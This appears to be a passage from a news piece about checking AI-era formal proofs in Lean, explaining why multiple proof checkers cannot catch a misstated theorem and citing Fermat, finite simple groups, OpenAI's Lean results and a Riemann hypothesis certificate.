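- Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the code was identical to Mathlib's statement.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several separately written checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

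Using several checkers protects against a bug in any one of them, and Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. But every checker would accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem. Adding checkers cannot remove this shared error, so someone has to read the statement.

The Xena post illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but allows a, b and c to be zero. That version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so it can have no valid proof. A mistake that made a theorem easier than intended would be harder to notice, because the proof could pass every check.

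Reading the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups among them. Sometimes the code proves less than a reader might assume. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only a corollary from the paper.

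The communities' certificate covers the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib. Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalized hypothesis, which extends the claim to a wider family of functions. Torres adds that the checks establish what the code proves but don't explain the proof.
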